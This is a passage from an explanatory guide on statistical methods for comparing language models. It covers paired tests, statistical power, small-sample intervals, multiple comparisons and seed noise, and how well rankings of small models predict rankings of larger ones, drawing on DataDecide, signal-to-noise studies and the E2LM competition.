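Readers often check whether two bars overlap, which is a poor test even when the bars are correct. The standard error of a difference between two equally uncertain means is √2 times the standard error of each, not twice, so when two 95% bars just touch, the p-value is already well below 0.05. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, puts it at about 0.006, meaning that equally good models would produce a gap at least this large only about 0.6% of the time. Bars of one standard error can be separate even when the difference isn't significant. When they just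 touch, the p-value is about 0.16 for large samples and 0.23 for three seeds per recipe.

In simulations for ecology, *Contrasting Diversity Values* found that 84% intervals come closest to making "no overlap" equivalent to a 5% test. But no interval width works for paired data, because the bars don't show which runs belong together. In the invented example, the one-standard-error bars are clearly separate although the unpaired test finds no significant difference, and the 95% bars overlap heavily (40.6 to 42.6 and 41.3 to 43.5) although the paired test does find one. An interval for the difference avoids both problems.

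### Comparing two models question by question

Pairing also works for questions. The item standard errors in the example ignore the fact that both models answered the same 1,172 questions. Miller recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question and finding the standard error of these differences:

paired standard error = √( Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )

Here dᵢ is the difference on question i, d̄ is the average difference and n is the number of questions. With right-or-wrong scoring, each difference is 1, 0 or −1. The standard error of d̄ is then approximately √(D/n), where D is the share of questions that exactly one of the two models gets right.

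Two unrelated models that each have 42% accuracy would disagree, with one right and the other wrong, on 49% of the questions, which gives the unpaired standard error of 2.0 points. Models trained on similar data tend to get the same questions wrong, so they disagree less often. If they disagree on 20% of the questions, the standard error falls to 1.3 points.

Suppose recipe B's model is right and recipe A's is wrong on 122 ARC-Challenge questions, and the reverse is true on 112. McNemar's test uses only these 234 questions and divides the difference of 10 by √234, which gives 0.65. To reach 1.96 with the same number of disagreements, the split would have to be about 132 to 102, a gap of 2.6 points in accuracy. A gap of about 0.8 points between two single models on ARC-Challenge is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, even after pairing.

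How often two models disagree can matter more than the size of the gap between their scores. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a study of questions about long videos, one group of comparisons had disagreement rates of only 2.5% to 7.5%. A 3.0-point gain in that group was more informative than a 3.5-point gain between systems that disagreed more often.

### How many questions does a 1-point difference need?

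The power of a test is the probability that it detects a true difference of a given size. The minimum detectable difference is usually the size that the test would detect 80% of the time. For this, the true difference has to be 1.96 standard errors to reach the critical value, plus 0.84 more so that 80% of results land above it. With right-or-wrong scoring, Miller's formula for the number of questions becomes approximately

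n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × D / δ²

where δ is the true difference. If two models disagree on 20% of questions, detecting 1 point takes 7.85 × 0.20 / 0.01², or about 15,700 questions. That is more than MMLU has. Halving the difference quadruples the number. The table turns the formula round and gives the minimum detectable difference, in percentage points, for benchmarks of a fixed size.

| Benchmark | Questions | 5% disagreement | 10% disagreement | 20% disagreement |
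|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| OLMES sample | 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

In *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026) recommend fixing the minimum detectable difference before the test and publishing the disagreement counts afterwards. In their pilot, they compared four models with versions compressed to 4 bits per parameter, using 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. The largest change was a 3.2-point drop for OPT-2.7B on WinoGrande. The minimum detectable difference was 4.0 points at 10% disagreement between the two versions and 2.8 points at 5%. They hadn't kept the answers to individual questions, so they couldn't tell which threshold applied or whether the drop exceeded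 it.

A test with low power also exaggerates the differences it finds. Suppose the true difference is 1 point and the paired standard error is 1.3 points. The test will detect the difference only about 12% of the time, and nearly every gap it detects will be more than 2.5 points. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* credits Card and colleagues (2020) with showing both low power and this exaggeration on GLUE, an older set of language tests.

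The same calculation works for training runs. If each recipe has a seed standard deviation of s, an unpaired comparison needs at least 15.7 × (s/δ)² runs of each to detect a difference of δ. For a 0.8-point difference and a standard deviation of 0.42, this gives between four and five runs, or about six after allowing for the t-distribution. Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured a standard deviation of 4.4 points after fine-tuning. With that much variation, detecting a 3-point difference would take more than 30 runs of each recipe.

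### Claims about new questions and new training runs

The paired seed test in the opening example supports a claim about new training runs, but only on these 1,172 questions. To support a claim about other questions, a researcher can test one pair of models question by question, though the result applies only to those two models.

*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) fine-tuned a 7B model on four amounts of data, each with seed 42, and performance seemed to improve steadily with more data. For one of the gains, the 95% interval over test questions excluded zero. But retraining at all four data sizes with three new seeds produced average scores that differed by only one question in 1,000.

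A researcher can account for both kinds of uncertainty by averaging each question's score over the seeds before subtracting. Suppose models from different recipes disagree on 20% of questions, and models from the same recipe with different seeds disagree on 16%. If the seeds affect each question independently, the per-question variance of a single-run difference is 0.20, of which 0.16 comes from the seeds and 0.04 from lasting differences between the recipes. Averaging three runs of each recipe reduces the variance to 0.04 + 0.16/3, or 0.093, which gives a standard error of 0.9 points on ARC-Challenge. With unlimited runs, the standard error would still be 0.6 points. A 0.8-point lead would not be significant in either case, so a claim about science questions in general would need a larger test.

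A non-significant difference doesn't show that two recipes are equally good either. In the opening example, the unpaired interval includes a 1.7-point advantage for recipe B. To claim equivalence, researchers have to choose a margin they consider negligible and show that the difference is smaller. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* does this for two of its model variants, using a margin of 0.01 in the loss.

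### Benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions

The item intervals so far rely on the central limit theorem, which says the average of many independent scores is approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested how well this works on small benchmarks. They simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions with a known true accuracy and counted how often each type of interval contained it. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse on smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the existing questions, also fell short of 95%.

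The failure is most obvious at the extremes. If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, the usual standard error is zero. For a single model, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, where p is the observed accuracy and z is 1.96:

( p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

For 20 right answers out of 20, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 83.9% to 100%. The other recommended interval is Bayesian and starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After S right answers out of n, the possible accuracies follow a Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For the same 20 answers, it runs from 83.9% to 99.9%.

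To compare two models, the paper recommends drawing many possible accuracies for each from these distributions and looking at the spread of the differences. The draws also give the probability that one model is better. If question-level results are available, a paired Bayesian version accounts for the correlation between the models and gives narrower intervals. The paper also provides a Bayesian method for questions that come in related groups.

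The main simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian methods because they generate accuracies from the same starting assumptions that those methods use. When Bowyer and colleagues tried mismatched assumptions, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the usual ones.

Most few-shot benchmarks are large enough that small-sample corrections barely change the interval. For a score of 42% on ARC-Challenge, the Wilson and ordinary intervals are almost identical. The corrections are more useful for COPA, which has 100 questions, and for single MMLU subjects, which average about 250. Using 1.96 to compute a 95% interval from three seeds is a much bigger error than skipping these corrections, because the interval's actual coverage is only 81%.

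### Averages over several benchmarks

Developers often compare models on their average score across several benchmarks, which reduces noise. If ten benchmarks have independent errors of equal size, the standard error of their average is about a third of the standard error of a single benchmark. But one benchmark can account for most of a gain in the average.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each document's web domain in front of its text for the first 90% of training, then trained on plain text for the last 10%. For a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained on 160 billion tokens, this raised the average over ten tasks from 55.7% to 56.7%. OpenBookQA rose by 5.2 points and TruthfulQA by 3.3, while three other tasks fell by 0.9 to 1.6. OpenBookQA alone accounts for more than half of the average gain. Researchers should choose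 the tasks before the run, because dropping OpenBookQA after seeing the results would unfairly remove the largest gain and keep the losses.

How certain the 1.0-point average gain is depends on whether the ten tasks are the only ones of interest or a sample of possible tasks. Gao and colleagues tested about 1,000 questions per task. If only these tasks are of interest and the two models disagree on 20% of the questions, the standard error of the average gain is about 0.5 points, so the gain is about two standard errors. If the tasks are a sample, the variation in gains between them matters too. The ten gains have a standard deviation of 2.1 points, which gives a t-statistic of 1.5, below the critical value of 2.26. The evidence that the method would help on ten other tasks is weak.

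The weights in an average are also a choice. The pre-pretraining study weights four task categories equally, so LAMBADA, the only benchmark in its category, counts for a quarter of the average. Weighting all ten benchmarks equally would change the gains from 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 to about 1.8, 1.8 and 1.6. That difference hardly matters here, but it could change the result of a closer comparison. The same problem arises within a benchmark. Neuhof and Benjamini's *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* found that model rankings vary substantially between MMLU subjects.

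### Many comparisons and selected seeds

Each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist. With ten independent tests, the chance of at least one false result is 40%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. If the learning-rate schedule in the opening example were one of six that the developer compared with recipe A, each paired test would need a t of 10.9 instead of 4.30, and its t of 8.0 would fall short.

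*Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) compares two variants of a training constraint with a baseline at three training lengths, using three seeds each. One variant had a worse loss than the baseline on every seed at all three lengths, but after a Bonferroni correction for the six comparisons, the difference remained significant at only the two longer lengths.

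Ranking a whole leaderboard takes many more comparisons. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) studies 37 models as stand-ins for survey respondents, which gives 666 pairs to compare. It calculates that, with 100 observations per model, correcting for all 666 comparisons raises the minimum detectable difference from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations. Getting back to 0.28 would take almost three times as many observations.

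Readers can't correct for selection if they don't know how many runs there were. The best of five runs that differ only in their seed scores, on average, 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. With a seed standard deviation of 0.4, a developer who compares the best of five runs with a single baseline run gains about half a point from selection alone. Adding seeds until a test passes, or leaving out a bad seed as a "failed run", has a similar effect. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* discloses that one of three seeds diverged in one setting and that the result there rests on the other two.

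A single seed can give a misleading result even if it wasn't chosen for that result. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports a control experiment on Pythia-1B that switched off randomly chosen attention heads. The original seed gave a value of 36%, while eight more seeds averaged 8%, with a maximum of 28%. A developer who has picked the best of many recipes can guard against a lucky seed by retraining the winner and the baseline with new seeds and reporting only the new runs.

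### When only one run is affordable

Many teams can't repeat their training runs. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* cites recent comparisons at 1 to 8 billion parameters that use one run per method. A question-by-question test still shows whether one of the two models is better. That is enough to choose which one to release, but a claim that one training method is better also needs an estimate of seed noise from another source.

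If scores from each recipe have a known standard deviation s across seeds, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × s, and must exceed 1.96 × √2 × s, or 2.77 × s, to be distinguished from seed noise. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) uses this rule for speech models, but warns that an estimate from six runs is accurate only to an order of magnitude. For one of its measures, the number of seeds needed fell from five to one between two settings of the same experiment, so developers shouldn't simply borrow a figure from a different kind of experiment.

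Gao and colleagues estimated the noise by repeating only part of a run. They took their ordinary 1.6B model at 90% of training and finished it three times with different data. The averages were 55.7%, 55.5% and 55.6%, a standard deviation of 0.1 points, although single tasks varied by up to 0.9 points. By the 2.77 rule, a gain of 0.3 points would be enough to count as real. Accounting for having only three runs raises this threshold to 0.6 points, still below the 1.0-point gain.

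The estimate is probably too low because the three runs share their starting weights and the first 144 billion tokens. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that changing only the data isn't a serious problem, but their runs differed from the first step. Runs that separate near the end, when the learning rate is already low, have much less time to diverge. The 1.0-point gain passes the 2.77 rule only if the standard deviation for complete retraining is below 0.36 points. It was 0.25 for the three baselines in the pre-pretraining study, and 0.36 and 0.39 for the 400M models in *ReScraper*, on different benchmark averages. One run of each therefore can't show whether the gain is real or mostly luck. The 0.2-point gain at 600M is too small to count as evidence by itself.

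Single runs in several settings can add up to better evidence. Gao and colleagues found a gain at all four model sizes and on both of the other datasets they tried. If the method did nothing, all six results would agree in direction only about 3% of the time. In the pre-pretraining study, 11 of 12 combinations of model size and data improved, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. These settings share test questions and some data, so the true probabilities are higher. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) uses three seeds in each of four settings. The same data-selection method came first in all 12 comparisons, but the paper still describes this as an observation instead of a formal test.

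Averaging several late checkpoints takes almost no extra compute and removes some of the noise within a run. In half of the 12 combinations in the pre-pretraining study, the BLiMP gain at the last checkpoint had the opposite sign to the average over six checkpoints. This never happened for the average of the other benchmarks. But checkpoints from one run can't replace runs with different seeds, because the run's seed affects all of its checkpoints.

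A few extra runs are often best used to repeat the baseline, since every new recipe can be compared with the same baseline runs. When one run of a new recipe is compared with k baseline runs, its lead has to exceed t × s × √(1 + 1/k), where t is the multiplier for k seeds in the coverage table. This assumes that the new recipe varies as much as the baseline. With a standard deviation s of 0.4 points, the lead would have to be 2.0 points with three baseline runs, 1.2 with five and 0.9 with ten.

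## Do rankings of small models hold for larger ones?

A difference between small models can pass every test in the previous section and still not hold at a larger size, and extra seeds can't show whether it will. The only direct check is to train the larger models too and see whether the ranking stays the same.

### Counting the pairs that keep their order

Decision accuracy is the share of model pairs whose order at small scale is the same at large scale. In this invented example, four models each have a small and a large version, trained on the same kind of text:

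| Model | Small version | Large version |
|---|---|---|
| A | 38.2 | 51.0 |
| B | 37.9 | 51.6 |
| C | 36.4 | 48.8 |
| D | 35.1 | 47.2 |

Four models make six pairs. A beats B when both are small and loses when both are large, while the other five pairs keep their order, so decision accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. Guessing at random would average 50%. With no ties, Kendall's τ, a common rank correlation, is twice the decision accuracy minus 1, or 0.67 here.

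Decision accuracy weights all pairs equally, so it doesn't show how much a wrong choice lowers the final score. In the example, the one error involves the two best models, so a developer who trusts the small models' scores picks A and gets a result 0.6 points below the best available.

### DataDecide

Magnusson and colleagues built DataDecide to measure decision accuracy for training data. Their 25 text collections include well-known ones such as C4 and FineWeb-Edu, and variants they made by filtering, mixing or leaving out a source such as Reddit or code. They trained models of 14 sizes on each collection, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds and about 100 tokens per parameter. This came to 1,050 models and about 820,000 H100 GPU hours. They stopped the second and third runs early at every size below 1 billion parameters.

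They tested the models on the ten OLMES benchmarks in the cloze form, using every question rather than a sample. For each pair of collections, the winner was the one with the higher average over three complete 1B runs. Ranking the collections by a single set of 150M models picked the winner in about 80% of pairs. The 25 collections form 300 pairs, so the ranking was wrong for roughly 60 of them.

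Based on the published model sizes and token counts, a 150M run takes about 2% of the compute of a 1B run, so training a 150M model on each of the 25 collections takes about half the compute of training one 1B model. Decision accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of compute, and a partly trained larger model was as good a guide as a fully trained smaller one that had used the same compute.

Some of the 60 errors may have little to do with scale. On most tasks, the standard deviation between 1B runs was as high as 2 points for some collections. The average of three such runs still has a standard error of 1.2 points, so when two collections score close together, the 1B ranking used as the correct answer is itself uncertain.

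The 80% figure also hides large differences between benchmarks. Small models predicted the 1B ranking on ARC-Easy with about a hundred-thousandth of the compute, but predicting it on HellaSwag took far more. On BoolQ, where small models often do no better than always answering "yes", predictions were better than chance only when they came from partly trained 1B models.

A developer can also train several sizes on each collection and extrapolate, using a scaling law. The usual method has two steps. The first fits a curve for how the loss L on the task falls with compute C, and the second fits an S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy:

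L = A / C^α + E

accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

The other letters are constants that the fit determines. In principle, this method should beat a ranking at one size, because it can predict that one collection will overtake another. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions, and none led to better decisions than the simple ranking for the same compute. The better versions' predictions of 1B accuracy were typically off by about 3 points, which is enough to reverse the order of two collections 2 points apart. The researchers often saw one collection overtake another, but they found it hard to tell real crossings from noise.

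### The signal-to-noise ratio

DataDecide shows which benchmarks work for this purpose, but few developers could repeat it for a new benchmark. Heineman and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to tell. Their idea is that a ranking should survive if the models' scores are far apart compared with the random movement of each score. They define

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score, over models with similar training compute

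noise = standard deviation of a model's last few checkpoint scores / their mean

and divide the first by the second. In the example, the small models' scores range over 3.1 points. If each model's score has a standard deviation of 0.5 points over its last checkpoints, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 6.2. The gap between A and B is only 0.3 points, less than the noise, so it isn't surprising that their order changed.

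Heineman and colleagues calculated the signal-to-noise ratio of the OLMES benchmarks from DataDecide models with 60 to 750 million parameters, and compared it with how well those models predicted the 1B ranking. The correlation was R = 0.791, so the ratio accounts for about 63% of the variation in decision accuracy. Signal and noise each correlated only weakly with decision accuracy on their own. HellaSwag, for example, has little noise, but its scores are close together, whereas ARC-Challenge has widely spread scores and a lot of noise. Measuring this spread requires a group of models, unlike the ratio in Madaan and colleagues' work, which uses a single model's score as the signal.

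Signal depends only on the best and worst models, so adding one terrible dataset to the comparison would raise it without making it easier to rank datasets whose models score similarly. Heineman and colleagues tried about 20 other measures of spread, many of which gave similar results, and kept the one whose ratio to noise correlated best with decision accuracy. Because they chose the measure for its correlation on these benchmarks, a new set would probably give a correlation somewhat lower than 0.791.

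Noise also affects scaling-law predictions. When the researchers predicted the scores of a 13B model on 30 tasks from smaller models, the prediction error correlated with the noise in that model's scores over its last 30 checkpoints (R = 0.653). They suggest that this noise sets a floor on the error. If the large model's score moves by 1% from one checkpoint to the next, a prediction within 0.2% of its final score is partly due to luck.

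### Measuring probability instead of accuracy

Replacing accuracy with a measure based on the model's probabilities has the largest effect of any intervention. Such a measure can improve long before accuracy does. For the earlier question about Earth's core, the table shows invented probabilities that a model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the prompt.

| Model | iron (right) | basalt | magma | quartz | All four | Iron's share | Correct? |
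|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, early | 0.10% | 0.40% | 0.30% | 0.20% | 1.0% | 10% | no |
| X, middle | 0.30% | 0.40% | 0.20% | 0.10% | 1.0% | 30% | no |
| X, late | 0.45% | 0.35% | 0.12% | 0.08% | 1.0% | 45% | yes |
| Y | 1.00% | 4.00% | 3.00% | 2.00% | 10.0% | 10% | no |

Between the early and middle checkpoints, model X's probability for the right answer triples, while its accuracy on this question stays at zero. Averaged over a thousand questions, such changes can reveal a difference between two training datasets well before accuracy does.

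Heineman and colleagues compared each benchmark's usual score with bits per byte, which here measures how well the model predicts the text of the right answer. The ratios below come from 1B models, and the decision accuracies come from using 150M models to predict the ranking of the 1B models.

| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
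|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 21.0 | 64.6 | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| Social IQA | 5.5 | 48.0 | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
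| Average of 30 tasks | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77.0% | 83.7% |

Decision accuracy improved on 90% of the benchmarks, and scaling-law error fell on 73%. A better ratio doesn't guarantee a better decision, since the ratio doubled on PIQA and tripled on ARC-Easy without improving decision accuracy on either. Averaging many tasks isn't necessarily more reliable, because several single benchmarks predict their own rankings better than the 30-task average in the last row does.

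This study's formula for decision accuracy uses the same metric at both scales, so the 90% for Minerva MATH seems to mean that results from small models predict which large model will have the better bits per byte, rather than which will solve more problems. Magnusson and colleagues set a harder test by keeping accuracy as the target for the large models and changing only the metric for the small ones. When they scored the small models by the probability of the right answer, decision accuracy rose from about chance to 80% on two programming benchmarks. On two mathematics benchmarks it stayed near chance, and it passed 80% only when they also changed the target to probability.

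With probability-based metrics, the small models' rankings were correct for more than 80% of pairs on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and the two programming benchmarks. This took 0.01% of the compute needed to train a 1B model, or about as much as it takes to train the suite's 10M model.

### When a rising probability misleads

Model Y in the table gives "iron" a higher probability than model X ever does, but it is no better at distinguishing the right answer from the wrong ones than X was at the start. It has only learned that the name of a rock or a metal is likely to come next. A metric that uses only the probability of the right answer would rank Y first.

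At very small scale this may be harmless or even useful. In DataDecide, the total probability of all the options, right and wrong, predicted the 1B ranking about as well as the probability of the right answer did. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that the total may reflect how much text on the subject a model was trained on. A corpus with more geology raises the probability of every geological answer, and will probably also produce a larger model that is better at geology. But once the small models had more than about a tenth of the target compute, accuracy and the metrics that penalise wrong answers tended to predict the ranking better, and the raw probabilities sometimes predicted it less well than before. By then, presumably, most of the models give high probability to the right kind of answer, and they differ in how well they pick the correct one.

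Measuring iron's share of the four probabilities avoids the problem with model Y, which then gets the same 10% as the early version of X. A developer could reasonably use the raw probability for the smallest trials and a comparative measure for larger ones. Accuracy is also worth checking once it rises above chance, since that is the score the final model will have to achieve.

### Dropping subtasks and averaging checkpoints

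Some benchmarks contain parts that add more noise than signal. Heineman and colleagues ranked MMLU's 57 subjects by their signal-to-noise ratio and found that the best 16 together had a higher ratio than the whole test. Using only those 16 raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. On AutoBencher, a benchmark with questions written by a language model, using only six subtasks raised it by 5 points. A bigger test therefore doesn't always give higher decision accuracy, even though more questions always reduce the item standard error. The gains could be smaller on training datasets that were not used to choose the subjects.

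The low-ratio subjects may contain more errors. An earlier check of MMLU found 20 subjects in which at least 5% of the questions had errors, and ten of these were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This overlap is suggestive but not strong evidence, because 20 subjects picked at random would include seven of them on average.

Averaging scores over the last few checkpoints helped too. Doing this for both the 60M and 1B models raised decision accuracy on the 30-task average from 68.9% to 71.3%. On individual benchmarks, decision accuracy mostly changed by less than a percentage point, and it fell slightly on a few, including Social IQA and MMLU Pro. Scaling-law error fell on 20 of the 30 tasks. Averaging also helps developers who want to stop weak runs early, because at almost any point in training, a running average of a model's scores predicted the final ranking better than its latest score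 did.

### The E2LM competition

Heineman and colleagues mostly adjusted existing benchmarks. Entrants to a competition at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference, had to submit benchmarks that would work from early in training. Yagoubi, Dahou and colleagues (2025) set out the plan in *NeurIPS 2025 E2LM Competition*. Most of the organisers came from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi. According to the E2LM Competition's *From Noise to Knowledge* (2025), the competition ran from 14 July to 10 November 2025 and had a first prize of $6,000.

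The organisers trained models with 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each. Each size had a deep, narrow model and a shallow, wide one, which at 1B had 32 and 16 layers. Teams received checkpoints from the first 200 billion tokens and had to submit a test of scientific knowledge with 100 to 15,000 questions. The organisers hid the later checkpoints so that nobody could fit a benchmark to them.

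Every team in the competition had to use the lm-evaluation-harness. According to TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC* (2026), a retrospective by the organisers and winners, the organisers froze the harness at one commit (an exact version of the code), and teams submitted their benchmarks as patches to it. Differences between entries therefore couldn't come from different versions of the harness. Of 128 registered teams, 12 submitted at least one benchmark that ran successfully.

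The overall score combined three criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Signal quality | 0.5 | whether scores rise steadily and smoothly over the first 200 billion tokens |
| Ranking consistency | 0.1 | whether the deep or wide model that leads early also leads later |
| Scientific compliance | 0.4 | whether a 1B model trained on science-heavy text beats one trained only on web pages |

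Half of signal quality is the rank correlation between score and training step, with negative values counted as zero. The other half is autocorrelation, which compares the sequence of scores with copies of itself shifted by one checkpoint, two checkpoints and so on. To measure ranking consistency, the organisers averaged each model's scores at checkpoints between 100 and 200 billion tokens to find the early leader at each size, then counted how many later checkpoints had the same leader.

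The baseline was MMLU in the cloze form. Yagoubi and colleagues scored it and 23 other benchmark versions, including these:

| Benchmark | Overall | Signal quality | Ranking consistency | Scientific compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, cloze form | 0.717 | 0.959 | 0.837 | 0.384 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.655 | 0.832 | 0.822 | 0.394 |
| HellaSwag | 0.590 | 0.992 | 0.936 | 0.000 |
| GSM8K | 0.566 | 0.655 | 0.915 | 0.369 |
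| MMLU, multiple-choice form | 0.360 | 0.285 | 0.574 | 0.400 |

Changing only the form of the MMLU questions doubled the overall score, almost entirely because the curves became smoother. HellaSwag had the smoothest curves and the most stable rankings, but its scores didn't distinguish the science-trained model from the web-trained one, so they wouldn't help a developer choose science data.

Ranking consistency, the criterion closest to the subject of this section, has the smallest weight and is based on only three pairs of models. For cloze MMLU, the early leader stayed ahead at every later checkpoint at 0.5B and 3B, but at 1B it led at only 51% of them, which is no better than chance. The average of 0.837 makes the rankings look more consistent than they were at 1B.

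### The winning entries

TII's retrospective describes three winning teams. It gives the cloze MMLU baseline a slightly higher score than the original plan, 0.731 instead of 0.717.

In its entry, *Early Signals of Scientific Knowledge*, Team Morai replaced accuracy with the log-probability of the right answer minus the average log-probability of the wrong ones. The team then kept only the half of the MMLU questions on which the probability of the right answer, averaged over the six models, rose most between the first and last checkpoints. The new metric alone scored 0.72, about the same as the baseline. Combining it with the selected questions raised the score to 0.801.

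*Do you Know your Dataset?*, by Team Shaikespear, mainly compared existing question sets. SciKnowEval, a collection of science questions, had the highest result at 0.76, followed by MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, at 0.75. When the team scored MMLU Pro by the log-probability of the right answer divided by the answer's length, the result fell to 0.63.

Team Noor won the prize for the best student solution with *Early-Stage LLM Evaluation*. The team automatically kept MMLU questions from subjects such as physics and mathematics. For subjects such as biology and medicine, it asked a language model five times whether each question was scientific and kept the question only if every answer was yes. It then removed every question without a rising trend. Its metric, the confidence margin, is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the most likely wrong answer. The team found this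 much smoother than accuracy, but TII's retrospective doesn't give an overall score for the entry.

The metrics of Morai and Noor are similar but can disagree. For the middle version of model X above, the confidence margin is ln(0.30/0.40), or −0.29, which correctly shows that the model still finds "basalt" more likely than the right answer. Morai's metric gives +0.41, because "magma" and "quartz" are very unlikely and pull down the average of the wrong answers. It can therefore give a model a positive score for rejecting implausible options even when the model still ranks a wrong answer first.

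TII concludes that confidence-based metrics consistently did better than accuracy at detecting gradual progress. The published scores only partly support this. Morai's metric made little difference without the selection of questions, and Shaikespear's did worse than accuracy. Shaikespear's metric may have done worse because it ignores the wrong answers, and these models were already large enough for comparisons between answers to matter.

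The organisers have since added the winning benchmarks to the harness, so developers can run them on their own models.

### Choosing questions because their curves rise

Morai and Noor both selected questions on which models improved during training. This can produce a rising curve even if the models learn nothing. Suppose a model learns nothing between two checkpoints, but its probability of giving the right answer changes at random on each question, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The probability will rise on half of the questions, and a benchmark made of only those questions will show an average gain of 1.6 points. Averaging over six models, as Morai did, would reduce this gain to about 0.65 points if the models' random changes were independent.

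Real learning surely explains part of the improvement in these entries, and the hidden checkpoints offer some protection. But they came from the same training runs, so they can't show whether the chosen questions would work as well on a new model. It would be fairer to choose the questions using some of the models and measure the curves on the others.

Selecting questions raised Morai's scientific compliance score from 0.4 to 0.6. Compliance has a weight of 0.4, so this added 0.08 points to the overall score, essentially the whole improvement. Compliance compares a science-trained 1B model with a web-trained one. The science-trained model was probably among the six that Morai used to choose the questions. If so, the selection favoured that model in the comparison.

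Filtering questions also changes what the benchmark covers. Morai's team noticed that its filter tended to remove questions with long answers. It also removed questions that the models hadn't begun to learn by the end of the early checkpoints, and these may be the ones that separate larger models. Shaikespear tried a filter that judged only text quality. The strictest setting kept 6,180 of 15,858 questions and lowered the score from 0.731 to 0.710, so a smaller set of cleaner questions doesn't necessarily give a better signal.

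### Abilities that small models can't yet stand in for

Rankings of small models fail most clearly on written mathematics. When Heineman and colleagues counted correct final answers, 150M models predicted the 1B ranking no better than chance on GSM8K and Minerva MATH. In DataDecide, probability-based metrics didn't solve this when the target was the number of correct answers. Training data makes a difference, though. The E2LM models, whose science mixture was almost a fifth mathematical web text, gave a fairly smooth curve on GSM8K, but not on the harder MATH benchmark.

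Small models rarely write correct programs, so they can stand in for larger ones on programming only if the evaluator scores the probability they assign to a correct program. A test that Shaikespear's team built from exams and quizzes at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, scored only 0.35. Many of its questions used symbols defined in an earlier part of the exam, which may partly explain the low score. On Social IQA, which tests everyday social judgement, rankings by accuracy at 150M parameters were right only 55% of the time.

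Nearly all of this evidence concerns the choice of training data. For architecture, the E2LM results cover only three pairs of models, and the early ranking of one pair didn't last. The "large" models are also small. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, Hugging Face's 3B SmolLM3 took almost 300 times the training compute of the largest models in DataDecide. The 13B results in Heineman and colleagues' study test how well a scaling law predicts one model's scores, not whether two models stay in the same order.
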